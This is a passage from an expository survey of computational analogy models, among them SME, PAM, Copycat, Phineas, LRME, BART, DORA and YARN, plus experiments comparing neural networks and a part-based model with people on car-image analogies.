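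**Inferences.** The CAUSE statement in the source contains A, C and E but has no counterpart in the target. SME copies it across and replaces each entity with its partner. The result is the guess that the nucleus's greater mass and its attraction together cause the electron to revolve around it, an inference that Crouse and colleagues also derive from this analogy. SME doesn't copy the statement about temperature, which has no connection to the winning mapping. If the source statement had mentioned an entity with no partner, SME would have put a placeholder in the target, in effect a guess that some such thing exists. (The program actually derives the inferences before it computes the scores, but neither step affects the other.)

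Falkenhainer and colleagues used SME to compare water flowing from a beaker to a vial with heat flowing from hot coffee to an ice cube. The descriptions included distracting details, such as that water and coffee are both liquids with flat tops. SME returned three interpretations. The one that paired water with coffee because of those shared attributes scored lowest, at 2.44. One that matched the vessels' diameters to the temperatures scored 3.94. The one that matched pressure to temperature scored highest, and it also produced the inference that the temperature difference causes the heat to flow.

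By 1989 they had run SME on more than 40 examples. To avoid getting good results just by adjusting the rules to each example, they used the same few sets of rules in all their psychological simulations. However, they had not systematically tested how much the results depend on numbers such as the 80%, and people had written the descriptions by hand.

### Why the program can't try everything

Scoring every possible mapping would find the best one, but the number of mappings grows rapidly with the number of entities. There are two one-to-one mappings with two entities on each side, six with three, 10! = 3,628,800 with ten, and about 1.3 trillion with fifteen. Crouse and colleagues note that finding the best analogical match is NP-hard, which means no known method is both fast and exact in every case.

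SME avoids most of the work by building mappings from relations. Each match between relations fixes several entity pairs at once, and requiring relations to have the same name removes most combinations before the search begins. Rich descriptions therefore help. If the two sides share one large connected system, there may be only one cluster and nothing to merge. The worst case is a flat list that repeats the same relation, such as twenty things described only as large. Every statement on one side can then match every statement on the other, and the number of combinations grows as N! for N statements. In 1989 SME took a few seconds on most examples its designers had tried, but the last stage of merging sometimes ran into this worst case.

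Later versions of SME merge greedily. They start with the highest-scoring cluster, add the next highest that doesn't conflict with it, and continue down the list. This is fast, but it doesn't guarantee the best mapping. For example, three clusters might score 5, 4 and 4, where the first conflicts with both of the others, which are compatible with each other. A greedy merge keeps only the first, for a score of 5, but the best mapping combines the other two, for a score of 8. This rarely happens when the descriptions have one dominant system of relations, because the first cluster then contains most of the score. Greedy merging is most likely to go wrong when the evidence for the right mapping is spread over many small matches.

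### Matching by degree

Requiring relations to have the same name has another drawback. Lu, Ichien and Holyoak (2021), in *Probabilistic Analogical Mapping with Semantic Relation Networks*, point out that a symbol such as HARM is no more similar to INJURE than to HEAL. Gentner required identical relations because, if relations only have to be similar, someone has to explain what makes them similar. The explanation might be that they have similar components, but then the similarity of the components has to be explained too. According to Turney, later versions of SME accepted similar relations but used rather rudimentary measures of similarity.

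Lu and colleagues' Probabilistic Analogical Mapping (PAM) model represents each side of the analogy as a network whose nodes are entities and whose links are relations. Each node and link has a vector, and the model measures the similarity of two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. It can therefore treat HARM and INJURE as similar even though their names differ.

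The model has to fill in a table M with a row for each source entity and a column for each target entity. The entry M_ii′ is the strength, between 0 and 1, of the pairing of source entity i with target entity i′. PAM looks for the table that is most probable given the two networks G and G′:

P(M | G, G′) ∝ P(G, G′ | M) · P(M)

The first factor on the right, the likelihood, measures how well the paired items resemble each other. Webb, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot visual reasoning through probabilistic analogical mapping*, who adapted the algorithm to photographs, write its logarithm as

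(1 − α) · Σ M_ii′ M_jj′ sim(r_ij, r_i′j′) / N(N − 1) + α · Σ M_ii′ sim(o_i, o_i′) / N

Here o_i is the vector of entity i, r_ij is the vector of the relation from i to j, and N is the number of entities on each side. The first sum runs over all pairs of relations and the second over all pairs of entities. The formula multiplies M_ii′ by M_jj′, so a relation counts only to the extent that both its ends are paired. This makes the constraint on matched arguments graded. The weight α sets how much the entities count compared with the relations.

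The sun–planet and nucleus–electron pairs can again serve as an example, with invented similarities. The right mapping (sun–nucleus, planet–electron) has a relation similarity of 0.9 and an entity similarity of 0.4. The wrong one (sun–electron, planet–nucleus) reverses the roles, so its relation similarity is 0.1, but its entity similarity is 0.6. At α = 0.5, the right mapping scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65, and the wrong one scores 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35. For any α, the scores are 0.9 − 0.5α and 0.1 + 0.5α, respectively.

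| α | Right mapping | Wrong mapping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (relations only) | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 (entities only) | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The wrong mapping wins only when α is above 0.8. At α = 1 the model has become the resemblance formula from the first section, with the same weakness. (Lu and colleagues' original formula leaves the relation term unweighted and multiplies only the entity term by α. In that version the switch comes at α = 4, so values of α from the two papers aren't comparable.)

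The second factor, P(M), is a prior that gives higher probability to clear one-to-one mappings. Lu and colleagues define it as exp((1/β) Σ M_ii′ log M_ii′), where β is a positive number. M log M is 0 when M is 0 or 1 and negative in between, so the prior probability is highest when every pairing is fully on or off. Each row and column of the table must also add up to 1, so no entity can be matched to several partners at full strength.

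PAM doesn't go through the possible tables one by one. It uses a procedure called graduated assignment, which starts undecided and sharpens its answer gradually:

1. Give every pairing the same strength.
2. Compute the support for each pairing from its entity similarity and from the relations that link it to other pairings, weighted by their current strength.
3. Replace each strength with exp(β × support), so that small differences in support become larger differences in strength.
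4. Rescale the rows and then the columns so that each adds up to 1.
5. Raise β by a tenth of its starting value and return to step 2.

In the example, all four strengths start at 0.5. With α = 0.5, the support for sun–nucleus is 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5) + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.425, and the support for sun–electron is 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.5) + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.325. If β starts at 10, the strength of sun–nucleus rises to 0.73 after one round. The strength of planet–electron rises by the same amount, which increases the support for sun–nucleus, whose strength rises to 0.91 and then 0.98 in the next two rounds. The pairings therefore influence one another early on, before any is settled, and their strengths move close to 0 or 1 as β grows. (The formula for the prior alone gets weaker as β rises, so this change comes from step 3.) Lu and colleagues run 500 rounds. With ten entities on each side, the table has 100 entries,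 whereas an exhaustive search would cover 3.6 million mappings. Like the greedy merge, the procedure can end with a mapping that is not the best one.

### How the model compares with people

Lu and colleagues tested the model on a task that requires several relations at once. The solver has to match an ordered triplet, such as weapon : gun : rifle, with mammal, dog and beagle in scrambled order. The pair weapon : gun alone isn't enough, because a gun is a kind of weapon just as a dog is a kind of mammal and a beagle is a kind of dog. Only the three relations together determine the mapping.

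The researchers recruited 1,329 people online, excluded 49 who reported being distracted, and gave each person only one problem of each type so that nobody could learn the pattern. People matched all three words correctly in 74% of the category problems, and PAM did so in 83%. On a second type, such as fin : fish : ocean against engine : car : garage, people scored 79% and PAM 89%. The researchers suggest that the model's lead may reflect uneven effort by the participants. More tellingly, both people and PAM did worst on the middle word of the category triplets and on the first word of the other type.

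Surprisingly, PAM did better than an exhaustive search. Each problem has only six possible orders, and a program that checked them all using the same relation vectors got 69%. That program gave every relation equal weight, whereas PAM first rescales the similarities so that a relation counts for less if it resembles many relations on the other side and more if it has a single close match. This adjustment seems to matter more here than a complete search. Both methods did badly when the researchers replaced the model's relation vectors with a cruder kind, the difference between the two words' vectors, so the matching procedure depends on the quality of the relations it receives.

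PAM also matched keywords in 20 science analogies and metaphors that Peter Turney compiled in 2008, such as the one between the solar system and the atom. Each side of an analogy has five to nine keywords. PAM matched 85% of the keywords correctly, and people matched 88%. But a version of PAM that ignored relations still reached 77%, so the meanings of the individual words account for much of this success. The triplet results are better evidence that the model uses relations.

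### Raven's matrices without practice

Andrew Lovett and Kenneth Forbus published the best-known application of structure mapping to matrix problems in 2017. Their model uses SME to compare the panels of each problem in the Standard Progressive Matrices, the 60-item Raven test. Suppose that the panels of a row contain one, two and three shapes. When SME aligns the first two panels, one shape in the second has no partner, and the model records as a new description that a shape has appeared. It can then apply SME again to the descriptions of whole rows and look for the answer that makes the last row change in the same way as the others. If two panels don't align well, the model describes them differently and tries again, for example by treating several lines as one shape. Letter-string problems also require this kind of re-representation.

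The model solved 56 of the 60 problems, which put it at about the 75th percentile of American adults. Problems that were hard for the model were also hard for people, especially those that required re-representation or more abstract descriptions of a row.

The researchers redrew the test problems as line drawings made of separate objects and loaded them into CogSketch, a program for interpreting sketches, so a person had already decided much of what counts as an object. CogSketch then worked out the shapes, sizes and spatial relations by itself. The researchers also wrote the vocabulary of spatial relations and the strategies for comparing rows with this kind of test in mind. The score therefore shows that structure mapping is sufficient for most of the test, given suitable drawings and strategies, but not that the model would handle an unfamiliar kind of puzzle. The score also can't be compared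 with the networks' scores on PGM or RAVEN, because those are different problems and the networks had to find the objects in the pixels.

### What replaces practice

Like SME's hand-written rules, PAM's comparison is a fixed calculation. It multiplies and adds similarities, and analogy problems never change the vectors it uses. Webb and colleagues note that the whole system could be trained on mapping problems, because errors can be passed back through every step of the algorithm. They chose not to do this because they wanted to explain how people solve analogies without direct training.

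Both methods still need a structured description of each side of the analogy. SME also needs the two descriptions to use the same names for the same relations. PAM needs vectors for words and for relations, and those come from training. Lu and colleagues took the word vectors from Word2vec, a program that derives them from which words appear near each other in text, here a collection of news articles. They took the relation vectors from a model called BART, which learned 135 relations, typically each from about 20 word pairs that have the relation and 70 that don't.

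BART was trained to recognise relations that include category and part–whole, which are exactly the relations the triplets test. Its training was therefore close to training on analogy problems, although it included no such problems and the mapping step was not trained.

Lu and colleagues also tuned the mapping step, searching for the value of α that gave the highest accuracy on the triplets. The best value was 0.1, which gives the entities little weight. They chose another setting, which makes the strongest relations in a vector stand out more, partly in the same way. Fitting two numbers is far less task-specific adjustment than training a network on a million problems, but the 83% is still the score of a model tuned to the task. The algorithm does not find α by itself, and a problem in which the entities matter more might need a different value.

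## Where structured descriptions come from

SME and PAM need no practice on analogy problems because each starts from a list of entities and relations, which a photograph or a page of text doesn't provide. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) argued that this list already contains most of the solution. Their case against SME rests on four claims:

1. People can describe any situation in many ways, and the useful description depends on the context.
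2. Whoever writes a description for SME has to choose one of these ways, and the result depends heavily on the choice.
3. The researchers who wrote SME's published examples knew which analogy they wanted and chose descriptions that suited it.
4. A separate module that turns raw situations into descriptions would not solve the problem, because perception is inseparable from the rest of thinking, even in principle.

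If all four are right, SME only finishes analogies that a person has mostly made already.

SME may match two facts or fail to, depending on how the programmer describes them, as its own designers point out in *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (Forbus, Gentner and colleagues, 1998). SME can't match LOUDER(Fred, Gina) with BIGGER(Bruno, Peewee), because the relations have different names. If the programmer rewrites the same facts as GREATER(LOUDNESS(Fred), LOUDNESS(Gina)) and GREATER(SIZE(Bruno), SIZE(Peewee)), SME matches them and pairs loudness with size.

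The claim about tailoring also has some merit. *The Latent Relation Mapping Engine* (Turney, 2008) reprints the description of the solar system that SME received, which has two entities and twelve expressions. Nine expressions are about mass, gravity, attraction and the orbit, and three are about temperature. Someone who didn't already have the atom in mind might have mentioned moons, comets or sunlight. Chalmers and colleagues wrote that such descriptions "were designed in just the right way for the analogy to be made" (quoted in Harkness, *Salient Sentence Summary*). They made a similar complaint about BACON, a program that rediscovers scientific laws from data. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways to interpret them, but BACON received only neat, preselected numbers.

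### How Copycat builds a description

Some early programs built some of their own descriptions. According to French's survey *The computational modeling of analogy making* (2002), Evans's program of the 1960s started from a low-level description of each figure and built a high-level one from it. Copycat, by Mitchell and Hofstadter, goes further by building its descriptions while it looks for the mapping.

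Suppose that abc changes to abd, and the problem is to change iijjkk in the same way. Copycat starts with little more than the letters and their order. Small rules called codelets then add to this description:

- Some codelets look for structure within a string. They might group the letters of iijjkk into ii, jj and kk, and then notice that each group follows the previous one in the alphabet.
- Others propose correspondences between strings, such as pairing the last letter of abc with the last group of iijjkk.
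- Others propose a rule for the change, such as "replace the last letter by its successor". Applied to groups instead of letters, this rule gives iijjll.

The codelets run one at a time, in a partly random order. A number called the temperature controls how much the program experiments. It starts high and falls as a good solution takes shape. If the program gets stuck, the temperature can rise again, and some codelets then remove parts of the description so that others can build new ones.

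Copycat can also match concepts that aren't identical. A network called the Slipnet links concepts that can replace one another, and the weight of each link affects how easily they do so. For example, abc runs forwards through the alphabet and cba runs backwards, so Copycat can match them by replacing "successor" with "predecessor". How Copycat describes a string therefore depends on the strings it is compared with, as the first claim requires.

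Chalmers and colleagues defended the tiny domain by arguing that perceiving the real world was still too hard. But the domain also makes it easy to overlook how much of Copycat is hand-coded. Mitchell and Hofstadter chose the Slipnet's links and weights, and Burns (1995), in *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, mentions the possible criticism that designers also write the codelets in advance. Copycat also receives letters as symbols, so it can't notice that b looks like an upside-down p.

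### The reply from SME's designers

Forbus and colleagues agree that perception and comparison affect each other, but deny that this makes them inseparable. Physiologists learn a lot by studying the lungs and the circulation separately, even though the two depend on each other. Mitchell's own analysis of Copycat distinguishes the parts that build descriptions from the parts that compare them.

Their main counterexample is Phineas, a program Brian Falkenhainer wrote in the late 1980s. In one run it received a description of how temperatures change when a hot brick goes into cold water.

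1. Phineas tried to explain the changes with the physics it had. This included nothing about heat, so it failed.
2. It searched its stored examples for similar behaviour and found one in which liquid flows until two pressures are equal.
3. SME matched the two behaviours, pairing pressure with temperature, and Phineas copied the explanation across as a new process, in effect heat flow.
4. The new process had gaps, because liquid flows along a path and nothing in the description of the brick was a path. Phineas's background knowledge included the facts that a fluid path is a kind of connection and that an immersed object touches the liquid, so contact could fill the role.
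5. Phineas then simulated the completed theory to see whether it explained the original temperatures.

Phineas added to its description of the brick while it worked out the analogy, yet SME remained a separate module. Forbus and colleagues suggest that vision could work in the same way. In one experiment, people said that an ambiguous figure had three prongs if they compared it with a three-pronged figure, and four if they compared it with a four-pronged one. A program could start with a rough description containing only "bumps", compare the figures, and use the result to decide which bumps to count as prongs.

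They also argue that Copycat is less flexible than SME. Suppose abc changes to abd, and the solver has to decide whether Mercury, Venus, Earth should likewise change to Mercury, Venus, Mars or to Mercury, Venus, Jupiter. SME could find the right answer from a description that gives the order of the letters in the alphabet and of the planets from the sun. Copycat's designers would need to have linked those two orderings in advance.

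They answered the charge that SME works only with tiny descriptions by comparing Copycat with Phineas, which uses SME. Copycat has 26 relational predicates, and its first published example involves 9 entities and 15 relations. Phineas has 174 predicates, and a comparable example involves 11 entities and 88 relations.

Phineas is good evidence against the claim that separate modules can't build descriptions, but it does little to answer the complaint about hand-coding, since people wrote its 174 predicates and its physical theories. Later programs that prepare input for SME also rely on hand-coded knowledge. Turney notes that CogSketch draws on more than 58,000 hand-coded concepts, and that a program that converts English text to SME's format uses more than 28,000 phrase patterns derived from a hand-built knowledge base.

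### Relations from patterns in text

Turney looked for relations in ordinary text instead. The first of his methods, Latent Relational Analysis (LRA), measures the relational similarity of two pairs of words. *Human-Level Performance on Word Analogy Questions by Latent Relational Analysis* (Turney, 2004) tested it on questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam. In one question, the test-taker picks the pair most like mason : stone from teacher : chalk, carpenter : wood, soldier : gun, photograph : camera and book : word.

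LRA searches a large collection of text for phrases that contain both words of a pair, such as "traffic in the street" for traffic : street. It also searches for variants with synonyms, such as traffic : road, using an automatically generated thesaurus. It then counts how often each connecting pattern occurs with each pair and smooths the counts with a standard technique, singular value decomposition. The counts for a pair form its vector, and LRA compares vectors by their cosine, as PAM does. Some invented counts illustrate the principle:

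| Pattern | mason : stone | carpenter : wood | teacher : chalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| X carves Y | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| X works in Y | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| X writes with Y | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Mason : stone has a cosine of 0.96 with carpenter : wood and 0.16 with teacher : chalk, so LRA would choose carpenter : wood. The method only requires the two words within each pair to occur together. Masons don't have to resemble carpenters, and the words "mason" and "carpenter" don't have to occur together.

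LRA answered 56% of 374 SAT analogy questions correctly without being trained on such questions. College-bound students averaged about 57%, and an earlier method with 64 hand-written patterns got 47%. The best method that compared only individual words got 35%, and guessing would get 20%, so most of LRA's advantage over guessing depends on relations between words.

The Latent Relation Mapping Engine (LRME) extends LRA from pairs to whole systems. Its input is two lists of terms in scrambled order. For the atom, the lists are:

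- planet, attracts, revolves, sun, gravity, solar system, mass
- revolves, atom, attracts, electromagnetism, nucleus, charge, electron

LRME looks for the one-to-one mapping M with the highest score:

score(M) = Σ simᵣ(aᵢ : aⱼ, M(aᵢ) : M(aⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j

With seven terms on each side, the sum covers 21 pairs and there are 5,040 possible mappings, few enough for a program to check them all. The intended solution matches mass with charge and gravity with electromagnetism.

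Turney wrote twenty such problems, on which PAM later matched 85% of the keywords. LRME matched 91.5% and his colleagues matched 87.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The best alternative he tried matched 76.8% and needed part-of-speech tags added by hand.

LRME doesn't need hand-written relations, but a person still decides which seven things matter about the solar system and makes sure that each has a counterpart in the atom. That is much of the work that Chalmers and colleagues said SME's programmers were doing. LRME's output is also less informative than SME's, because a list of paired words contains no causal statements that a program could transfer to the target.

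### Relations as differences between word vectors

A simpler idea is to represent the relation between two words by the difference between their vectors. To solve A : B :: C : ?, the solver computes

D ≈ B − A + C

and looks for the word whose vector is nearest. The four words form a parallelogram, since the step from A to B is the same as the step from C to D. Psychologists proposed this in 1973, and it became famous when word vectors learned from text gave king − man + woman ≈ queen.

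The result is less impressive than it looks. Programs usually get the right answer because they exclude the three words in the question, as Tal Linzen showed in 2016. Suppose, with invented coordinates, that man is at (1, 0), woman at (1, 0.3), king at (5, 0) and queen at (5, 0.8). Then king − man + woman gives (5, 0.3), which is 0.3 from king and 0.5 from queen, so the nearest word is king unless king is excluded. Other researchers found in 2017 that the similarities among the three given words largely predict the standard answers, even when the relation is ignored. The formula also can't represent symmetrical relations. In hot : cold :: cold : ?, the answer is hot, but the formula takes another step in the same direction, away from hot.

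In 2020, Joshua Peterson and colleagues found that the formula predicted people's most common answers well, but that simply ranking words by their similarity to C better predicted the full range of answers. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*. The formula might describe good analogies correctly, and people might not be very good at producing them.

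To test this, Liu and colleagues gave Peterson's 846 problems to six language models and had people rate the answers on a seven-point scale. Raters preferred five of the models' answers to people's, but only by 0.08 to 0.18 points on average. The preference was stronger when the model's answers fitted the parallelogram better than people's did, as measured in GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from text. It was not stronger when the model's answers were more similar to C. The models' advantage largely disappeared when only the most common answers were compared, so it came mostly from the weaker, unusual answers that some people gave.

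They then adjusted the GloVe vectors to fit the parallelogram better, using 123,454 analogies they had assembled from 4,422 related word pairs. The formula's top-ranked word matched a person's answer 9.8% of the time, up from 4.8%, and its correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.16 to 0.24.

This support is modest because a correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in ratings, and similarity to C still predicts the full range of answers better on average. The study also provides little evidence about how a solver finds an answer, because the language models' internal representations predicted the ratings less well than GloVe did. The improved vectors were trained on more than 100,000 analogies, so they no longer come from text alone.

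### Learning relations from examples

BART, the model that supplies PAM's relation vectors, uses labelled examples instead. Hongjing Lu, Ying Nian Wu and Keith Holyoak described the relevant version in 2019. It takes the Word2vec vectors of two words as input.

The difficulty is that pairs with the same relation can differ on different features. Love and hate differ in emotion, while rich and poor differ in wealth, but both are pairs of opposites. Suppose the differences between love and hate on three features are (0.8, −0.1, 0), and those between rich and poor are (−0.1, 0, 0.8). The cosine between these two sets of differences is −0.12, so the parallelogram method treats the relations as unrelated. BART also uses the features sorted by the size of the difference, which turns both lists into (0.8, 0, −0.1). The model can then learn that opposites differ a lot on some feature and very little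 on the rest.

For each relation, BART learns weights that turn these features into the probability that a new word pair has the relation. Lu and colleagues used 135 relations with PAM, so each pair gets a list of 135 probabilities, and comparing two pairs' lists measures their relational similarity. In the 2019 study, this method solved simple verbal analogies about as accurately as people. But someone has to choose the relations and label the training pairs.

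DORA (Discovery of Relations by Analogy), which Leonidas Doumas, John Hummel and Catherine Sandhofer published in 2008, learns relations without such labels. It starts with flat lists of features, such as *animal, grey, big* for an elephant and *vehicle, metal, big* for a truck.

1. The network compares the two objects by activating both lists at once. "Big" is on both, so it becomes about twice as active as the other features.
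2. A new unit strengthens its connections to whatever is active at the time, and so connects most strongly to "big".
3. Comparisons with other large objects strip away the remaining accidental features. The network then has a separate unit for bigness that it can attach to any object.
4. If larger and smaller objects keep appearing together, comparing those scenes leads another unit to join the two roles into a single relation, bigger(x, y).

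The network also has to record which object fills which role, which it does through timing. In bigger(elephant, mouse), the unit for the larger role fires close in time to the unit for the elephant, and the smaller role then fires close to the mouse. Martin and Doumas (2017), in *A mechanism for the cortical computation of hierarchical linguistic structure*, argue that this timing keeps each role separate from its filler, so the network can reuse the role with another filler. They also report that DORA reproduces many findings about how people, including children, learn relations.

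DORA comes closest to learning structured descriptions from unstructured input. It does this through comparison, which SME applies to descriptions that already exist. But DORA can't learn bigness unless something like "big" is already among its input features.

### Language models as the source of descriptions

A language model can describe almost any text without a fixed list of relations. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents YARN, a system that uses a language model to prepare stories for a mapping program. The task is to decide which of several stories is analogous to a given one.

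In one story, Johnny has too many projects, keeps working hard and gets a raise. The language model splits the story into short event phrases, such as "Johnny had too many projects". It then gives each event a general label ("tasks workload"), a label for its value to the main character ("struggle") and a label for its place in the plot ("main event"). It can also summarise a stage of the plot in one phrase. A mapping program compares the labels across stories and greedily builds a one-to-one mapping, much as later versions of SME do. It then chooses the story with the highest score.

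The table shows the percentage of problems solved with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The short stories have four answer options and the longer ones have two. "Near" means that the right answer resembles the original story on the surface, and "far" means that it doesn't.

| Method | Short stories | Longer, near | Longer, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Language model alone, direct answer | 37 | 52 | 52 |
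| Language model alone, reasoning step by step | 41 | 79 | 42 |
| Mapping event phrases | 17 | 67 | 24 |
| Mapping general labels | 41 | 67 | 46 |
| Mapping general labels with value labels | 46 | 63 | 47 |

The labels nearly double the mapping program's score on far analogies, but that only brings it close to guessing. On the short stories, YARN does better than the language model alone, though Khojasteh and colleagues warn that the right answer there often has the same grammar as the original. In a preliminary test, a method that compared the stories' sentence structure scored about 60%. On the longer, near analogies, the language model scored 88% when it read the whole story and inferred its message, well above YARN.

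YARN is also a weak test of structure mapping because of how it compares events. For two events p and q in one story and p′ and q′ in the other, the basic score is

½ [cos(p, p′) + cos(q, q′)]

This has the same form as the resemblance formula from the first section. It doesn't include the relation between p and q, so the program can use that relation only if the language model has put it into the labels. Even then, the vectors may not capture it. Khojasteh and colleagues found that "reward for hard work" and "rejection after hard work" can get a high similarity because they share words. The only versions of YARN that did better than guessing on all four types of longer story reduced each story to a single phrase, so there were no separate parts to map.

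Some of the errors came from the language model. For example, it labelled "Lily told a joke" as "message speech", which leaves out that the joke was meant to help overcome a difficulty. A label can also be reasonable for one story but not suit the story being matched with it. Khojasteh and colleagues propose that future systems might write the labels for both stories together, which is close to what Chalmers and colleagues asked for in 1992.

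### What still needs training

Unlike SME's early examples, none of these methods needs a person to write out every relation. Most of them still need training or large amounts of data, but to produce the descriptions rather than to learn from analogy problems. The adjusted vectors of Liu and colleagues are the exception. For images, a network that has learned to label the parts of objects can supply the descriptions.

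People still supply some of the structure, such as LRME's word lists, BART's choice of relations and DORA's features. Most of the newer methods also describe each side of an analogy separately. Copycat and Phineas could revise a description in response to a comparison, but only using knowledge their programmers had written.

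## Direct comparisons of the two approaches on images

Lovett and Forbus's score on Raven's test isn't comparable with the trained networks' scores. Ichien and colleagues built a set of problems about cars that both kinds of solver could attempt from raw pixels and that people could attempt too.

### The car problems

Each problem has a picture of a whole car (A), a close-up of one region of that car (B) and a picture of a different type of car (C). The solver chooses the close-up that completes the analogy. If A is a sedan, B is the sedan's door and window, and C is an SUV, the four options are:

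- the SUV's door and window, which is the right answer
- a different region of the SUV
- the sedan's door and window
- a different region of the sedan

The "different region" is only slightly different from the correct one. If the right answer frames the door and window as complete parts, the wrong answer is a crop that cuts across them, and vice versa.

Ichien and colleagues made 128 problems by combining four pairs of cars, four regions and eight problem types. The types differed in whether the two cars faced the same way, whether the region contained whole parts or pieces of parts, and whether the region was visible in the whole-car picture or hidden from that camera angle, like the trunk of a car photographed from the front.

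The researchers recruited 79 people online and gave each of them 32 problems. Beforehand, everyone did one practice problem about a different relation (a gas pump powers a lawnmower as a battery powers a flashlight), and nobody received feedback. People chose correctly 61% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. All three features affected their accuracy:

| Feature | Easier version | Harder version |
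|---|---|---|
| Direction the cars face | same, 65% | different, 56% |
| Region | whole parts, 64% | pieces, 58% |
| Region in the whole-car picture | visible, 63% | hidden, 59% |

Individual scores ranged from 9% to 97%. Most wrong answers were either the right region of the wrong car or the wrong region of the right car.

### Three solvers

Ichien and colleagues trained two neural networks on analogies. They generated 30,000 problems from five types of car, used 27,000 for training and kept 3,000 to check progress. The 128 test problems used other images.

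The Siamese Network converts the source pair (A and B) into a vector of 512 numbers and does the same for each candidate pair (C and one option). Training moves the correct pair's vector closer to the source pair's and moves the incorrect ones away. The network then picks the candidate pair whose vector is closest to the source pair's. The Relation Network combines the features of the source pair with those of a candidate pair and scores how likely the two pairs are to share a relation.

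The researchers' part-based comparison model, which had no analogy training, works in three steps:

1. A network assigns every pixel of a picture to the background or to one of 31 car parts, and also predicts the type of car. It learned this from 30,000 labelled pictures of whole cars.
2. The model merges the 31 parts into 13 categories, so that all four doors count as "door". It then calculates what share of the car's pixels falls into each category. These 13 shares and five numbers for the type of car form a vector, f.
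3. The model subtracts the vector of the whole car from the vector of the region, for the source and for each option, and picks the option D whose difference points in the direction most like the source's.

As a formula, the model picks the D with the smallest value of

1 − cos(f_B − f_A, f_D − f_C)

This is the idea behind king − man + woman, applied to parts of cars instead of words. The invented example below uses only four part categories and two types of car. The last column shows the cosine between each option's difference and the source's difference.

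| Picture | Door | Window | Wheel | Other | Sedan | SUV | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: whole sedan | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 | |
| B: sedan's door and window | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| C: whole SUV | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 1 | |
| Right answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Wrong region | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Wrong car | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.37 |
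| Both wrong | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0.06 |

The wrong-car option is a worse match because going from a whole SUV to a sedan's door changes the type of car, and the source pair has no corresponding change. The real vectors are noisier. The network identified the type of car in 99% of whole-car test images but only 71% of close-ups, because its training included no close-ups.

### Accuracy, and how the Relation Network got its score

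The part-based model chose correctly 61% of the time, the same as people. The Relation Network scored 56% (53% in Ichien and colleagues' first version of the study, from 2021) and the Siamese Network 38%. Only the part-based model, like people, did worse on the harder version of each of the three features, though both networks did worse when the cars faced different ways.

The researchers also measured how far each model's accuracy was from people's across the eight problem types, using the root mean squared difference. The part-based model was off by 7 percentage points. The 2023 paper gives 17 points for the Siamese Network and 23 for the Relation Network, but these two figures seem to be swapped. The root mean squared difference can't be smaller than the gap in average accuracy, which is 23 points for the Siamese Network (61 minus 38). The 2021 version gave 24 points for the Siamese Network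 and 17 for the Relation Network.

More practice problems would probably not have helped the networks. Ichien and colleagues trained them on sets of 5,000 to 30,000 problems, and the networks' accuracy stopped improving by 10,000. The Relation Network did well on new problems from the generator that made its training set, so it struggled with the 128 test problems because they differed from those it was trained on. The part-based model's analogy score kept rising as the number of labelled pictures grew.

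Then the researchers removed the whole-car pictures and left only the close-ups (B and the four options). Nobody can solve the analogy without A and C, and the Siamese Network and the part-based model dropped to chance. The Relation Network gave exactly the same answers as before. It had learned to pick the option that looked most like B without being identical to it, a shortcut that solves about half the problems.

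Ichien and colleagues attribute this to the network's design. It joins the features of the pictures, and nothing in its training forces it to represent how a region relates to a whole car. They also ran a control in which the Relation Network received the part-based model's vectors instead of pixels. With this input, the network no longer learned the shortcut, but its overall accuracy did not improve.

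The control helps separate the effect of the input from that of the comparison procedure. A network that was given the same part description but had to learn the comparison did not reach 61%. But the researchers did not test the opposite combination, a fixed comparison of vectors without part labels.

### Marking the matching spot on another car

Since a shortcut could solve half of the four-term problems, Ichien and colleagues designed a second task without answer options. One picture shows a car with a red marker and a green marker, each on a wheel, a bumper or the roof. The solver puts markers on the corresponding spots of a different car, which faces the same way or is turned 120 degrees.

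Forty-two students did the task. To make the models comparable, the researchers cropped a square around each source marker and used it as B. They then slid a window across the second car in five-pixel steps and had the model choose among the hundreds of resulting positions. None of the models was trained further.

The table gives the average distance, in pixels, from the mean position that people chose. The cars were about 317 pixels wide and 202 high. The people's row gives the distance of individual people's choices from that mean. The models' rows give the range over six window sizes.

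| | Same direction | Different direction |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.9 | 16.0 |
| Part-based model | 17.0–19.5 | 28.0–43.0 |
| Relation Network | 36.6–60.7 | 63.2–84.8 |
| Siamese Network | 66.4–98.3 | 72.6–107.5 |

The part-based model was closer to people than either network at every window size, though still further from the human mean than a typical person. Ichien and colleagues call it robust to window size, which is true when the cars face the same way. When they face different ways, its error grows from 28 pixels with the smallest window to 43 with the largest.

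The Relation Network used the same shortcut as before. With a wheel as the source patch, it gave high scores to the second car's wheels, and its scores had the same pattern when the researchers removed the whole-car pictures. When they gave it the whole cars and a blank patch, it scored the background highest, which looks most like a blank.

The result is less damning here than in the four-term problems, because a system that matches appearances well would do well at finding the wheel on another car. It would need the wheel's relation to the whole car mainly to tell the front wheel from the back one. The markers were also on wheels, bumpers and roofs, which the part-based model had learned to label, and none was on a hidden region or an arbitrary piece.

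### Advantages built into the part-based model

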